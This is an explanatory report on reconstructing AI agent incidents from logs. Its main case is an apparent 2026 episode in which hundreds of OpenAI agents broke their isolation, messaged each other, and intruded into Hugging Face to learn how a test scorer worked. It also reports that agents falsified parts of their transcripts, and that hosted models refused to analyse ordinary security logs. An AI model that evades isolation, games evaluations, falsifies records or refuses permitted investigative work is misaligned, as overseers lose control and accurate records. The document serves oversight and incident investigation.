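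If record F lacked the words "one retry", the investigator could still show that the developer permitted this deletion, but might not be able to explain later ones. Suppose the agent deleted three more branches the next morning without any check. The log would not show whether the developer's click had permitted those deletions too or the monitor had failed.

A hash chain would verify in all three cases, because it covers only what the software wrote.

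### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

The branch session has one agent and lasts about two minutes, whereas the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents. They belonged to a group of roughly 1,200 that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, but the agents found a way to exchange messages. The figures for the attack come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist.

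The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits from late July to mid-August. They agreed with OpenAI to examine seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed anything. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and the full extent of the security breach. The investigators could not query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for each dataset. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

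OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. In return, the report opens with a statement that, except where noted in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important. OpenAI also limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others.

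Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. During the second visit, they found that this set probably contained less than half of the relevant activity, and OpenAI later estimated the share at roughly 30%. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300 unredacted transcripts.

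The larger set changed the findings as well as the totals. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. All the cases they found were small tests that were easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times, but not the times of individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them with their own method. They consider the method reasonably well validated but warn of small errors. In one case, three agents seemed to have made a discovery before the agent whose version spread, and the investigators could not tell whether those three had failed to publicise it or the estimated times were wrong.

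The investigators also had to rebuild the agents' messages from about 1.2 million message board entries that OpenAI supplied, most of them fragments of files. They identified roughly 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages, then traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. Before the third visit, they had mistaken a recurring word on the board for a phase of some project. It was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work.

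To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. They found the exact action for 93. For another six they found the likely author but not the action, often because part of the transcript was missing, and for one they found nothing. (The published breakdown of these results adds up to 101, so there is a small counting error somewhere.)

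From this test, they concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. The sample does not quite support the first claim, since one failure in 100 is consistent with a true share as low as about 94.5%. The test also covered only the main board. It could not reveal agents that communicated only elsewhere, because they would be missing from both the messages and the transcripts.

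Nobody could have read that much material in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages. Wijk and colleagues describe the agents as often unreliable and say some of their errors went unnoticed for a while. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the incident, and during the analysis it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Figures such as the 700 participants depend on its classifications, so they are best read as estimates.

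### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face had to start its reconstruction without the agents' reasoning or OpenAI's transcripts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, drew on more than 17,000 recorded events. The disclosure could describe what the attackers did but could not identify the model they ran on.

Hugging Face published a fuller timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. According to the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company retrieved some of the attackers' logs from an outside machine they had used as a base and matched them with its own platform's records. It recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

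Both investigations place the peak of the attack on July 11, the third day. Hugging Face's interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), shows a spike that day, and messages on the agents' board also peaked then. Because the evidence came from different systems, this agreement supports both accounts.

Hugging Face believed that the attackers wanted to steal the answers to their test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. An attacker with either aim could have opened the same files, so it was hard to tell the two apart from Hugging Face's records. The agents' reasoning is better evidence of motive, though a model's stated reasons can be incomplete. Hugging Face had presented its explanation as an inference, so the later finding corrected one part of its account without discrediting the rest.

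The timeline's summary also refers to "the agent", while OpenAI's records show hundreds of agents. An affected company's log may give a fairly complete account of what happened to its systems without reliably identifying who did it.

Some of the difficulties were in interpreting evidence that Hugging Face already had. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a second-hand summary, reports that several security tools produced signals during the attack but that nothing combined them. The attackers had also encoded their traffic, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter as many stolen secrets as a search after decoding.

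Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could easily connect its evidence with the other's. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke certain credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

Hosted commercial models refused to analyse Hugging Face's logs because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Any organisation that plans to use a model for investigations should test beforehand whether the model will analyse such material.

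### The Microsoft 365 Copilot logging gap

In July 2025, security researcher Zack Korman found that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, sometimes read files without creating the expected entry in the customer's audit log. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, this happened when a user asked Copilot to summarize a file without linking to it, and could also happen by chance. Korman noticed the problem while testing a product feature that relied on the log.

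Other accounts support the finding but differ on what was missing. Pistachio calls the log empty, while heise online's *AI assistant* (2025) reports that Copilot produced an empty entry. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Redmond, 2025), a post on Microsoft's community forum, refers to missing file data and says new records contain it. An investigator could at least count empty entries and ask the users about them, but if there were no entries, nothing would show which conversations to examine.

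Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it on August 17, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. It did not issue a CVE, the public identifier for a known security flaw. Pistachio quotes Microsoft's explanation that customers would get the fix automatically, without installing anything. On August 14, Microsoft told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers. Pistachio adds that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported the same problem a year earlier.

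Microsoft's explanation covers customers' future security but not their existing logs. Suppose a company is investigating whether an employee who left in July 2025 read a client's file, and its log shows no access through Copilot. The investigator should mark the question "unknown", but if she hasn't heard about the flaw, she will probably conclude that the employee never opened the file.

OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) notes that no specific harm had been described. This offers little reassurance, because the flaw would have hidden evidence of any misuse.

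Pistachio explains that Copilot's reads normally appear as Copilot interactions, not as file accesses by the user. When the Copilot entry omitted the file, the user's access history would therefore not have shown the read either. An independent record of every read, kept by the file store, would have revealed the omission.

### Rehearsing an investigation

An organisation can look for such gaps before a complaint arrives. Every three months, for example, it could try to reconstruct 20 randomly chosen past interventions from the log, along with five staged sessions in which testers perform known actions. The staged sessions are necessary because the log may be the only record of a real case, leaving nothing to check the reconstruction against.

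The investigator should have had no part in the cases. She starts with the routine record and has to request any text through the normal approval process. For each case, she answers the four questions from the branch session: what the monitor saw, how it decided, what the system did and how people responded. As in a real investigation, she marks each part of her account as recorded, inferred or unknown.

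Someone else then scores her account against facts she did not have, such as the testers' notes, the Git server's record or an interview with the user. The scorer should count wrong answers separately from unknowns, because an investigator who is confidently wrong may blame the wrong person, while one who answers "unknown" will look for more evidence. "Unknown" is the correct answer when no record could settle a question, such as whether the developer read the nine names.

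Suppose the 25 cases produce 100 answers, of which 78 are correct, six are wrong and 16 are "unknown" even though the log should have contained the answer. The company should report these numbers along with the median time per case and the amount of private content opened, measured for example by the number of text items and the number of people mentioned in them. If an investigator gets every answer right by reading whole sessions, this shows that the log contains enough information, but it doesn't show that the access rules are sufficient.

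To find out how much the text helps, a second investigator can work through the same cases with only the routine record. If both are equally accurate about what the system did, real investigators probably don't need to open the text to answer that question. Some cases should also be more than 90 days old, so the company learns which questions it can still answer after deleting the text.

A rehearsal based on past interventions can't find events that never reached the log. To find them, the company can adapt the test that Wijk and colleagues used. It can pick 100 deletions at random from the Git server's record and look for each in the gateway's log, then repeat the test in reverse by picking deletions from the gateway's log and looking for them in the Git server's record.

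Rehearsals also expose real people's text to another reader. The company should log that person's access as it would any other, and use staged sessions wherever they would test the same thing.

### When to add data and when to add links

After scoring, someone with full access should search every available record for the facts that the investigator got wrong or could not find, to learn what to change.

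| Result of the full search | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is in no record | OpenAI's transcripts had no time for each action | Save more data |
| The fact is in a record that nothing connects to the case | Hugging Face's tools produced separate signals | Add shared identifiers |
| The investigator was not allowed to see it | The first 285 transcripts left out most of the activity | Change the access rules or the search |
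| Two records contradict each other | Agents falsified parts of some transcripts | Keep an independent record |

Suppose that 14 of the 22 failures in the rehearsal came from missing links. In many of them, the log contained both a permission and a later command, but the investigator had to match them by time and sometimes chose the wrong pair. Adding the override's identifier to each execution record would fix this without saving more of anyone's text. Saving whole sessions would give the investigator more to read, and she would still have to guess which permission applied.

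Links also reduce privacy, because an identifier shared by several systems makes it easier to follow one person through all of them. The company should therefore add only the links needed to fix a failed answer. It should then repeat the failed cases with a new investigator, since the first one already knows the answers.
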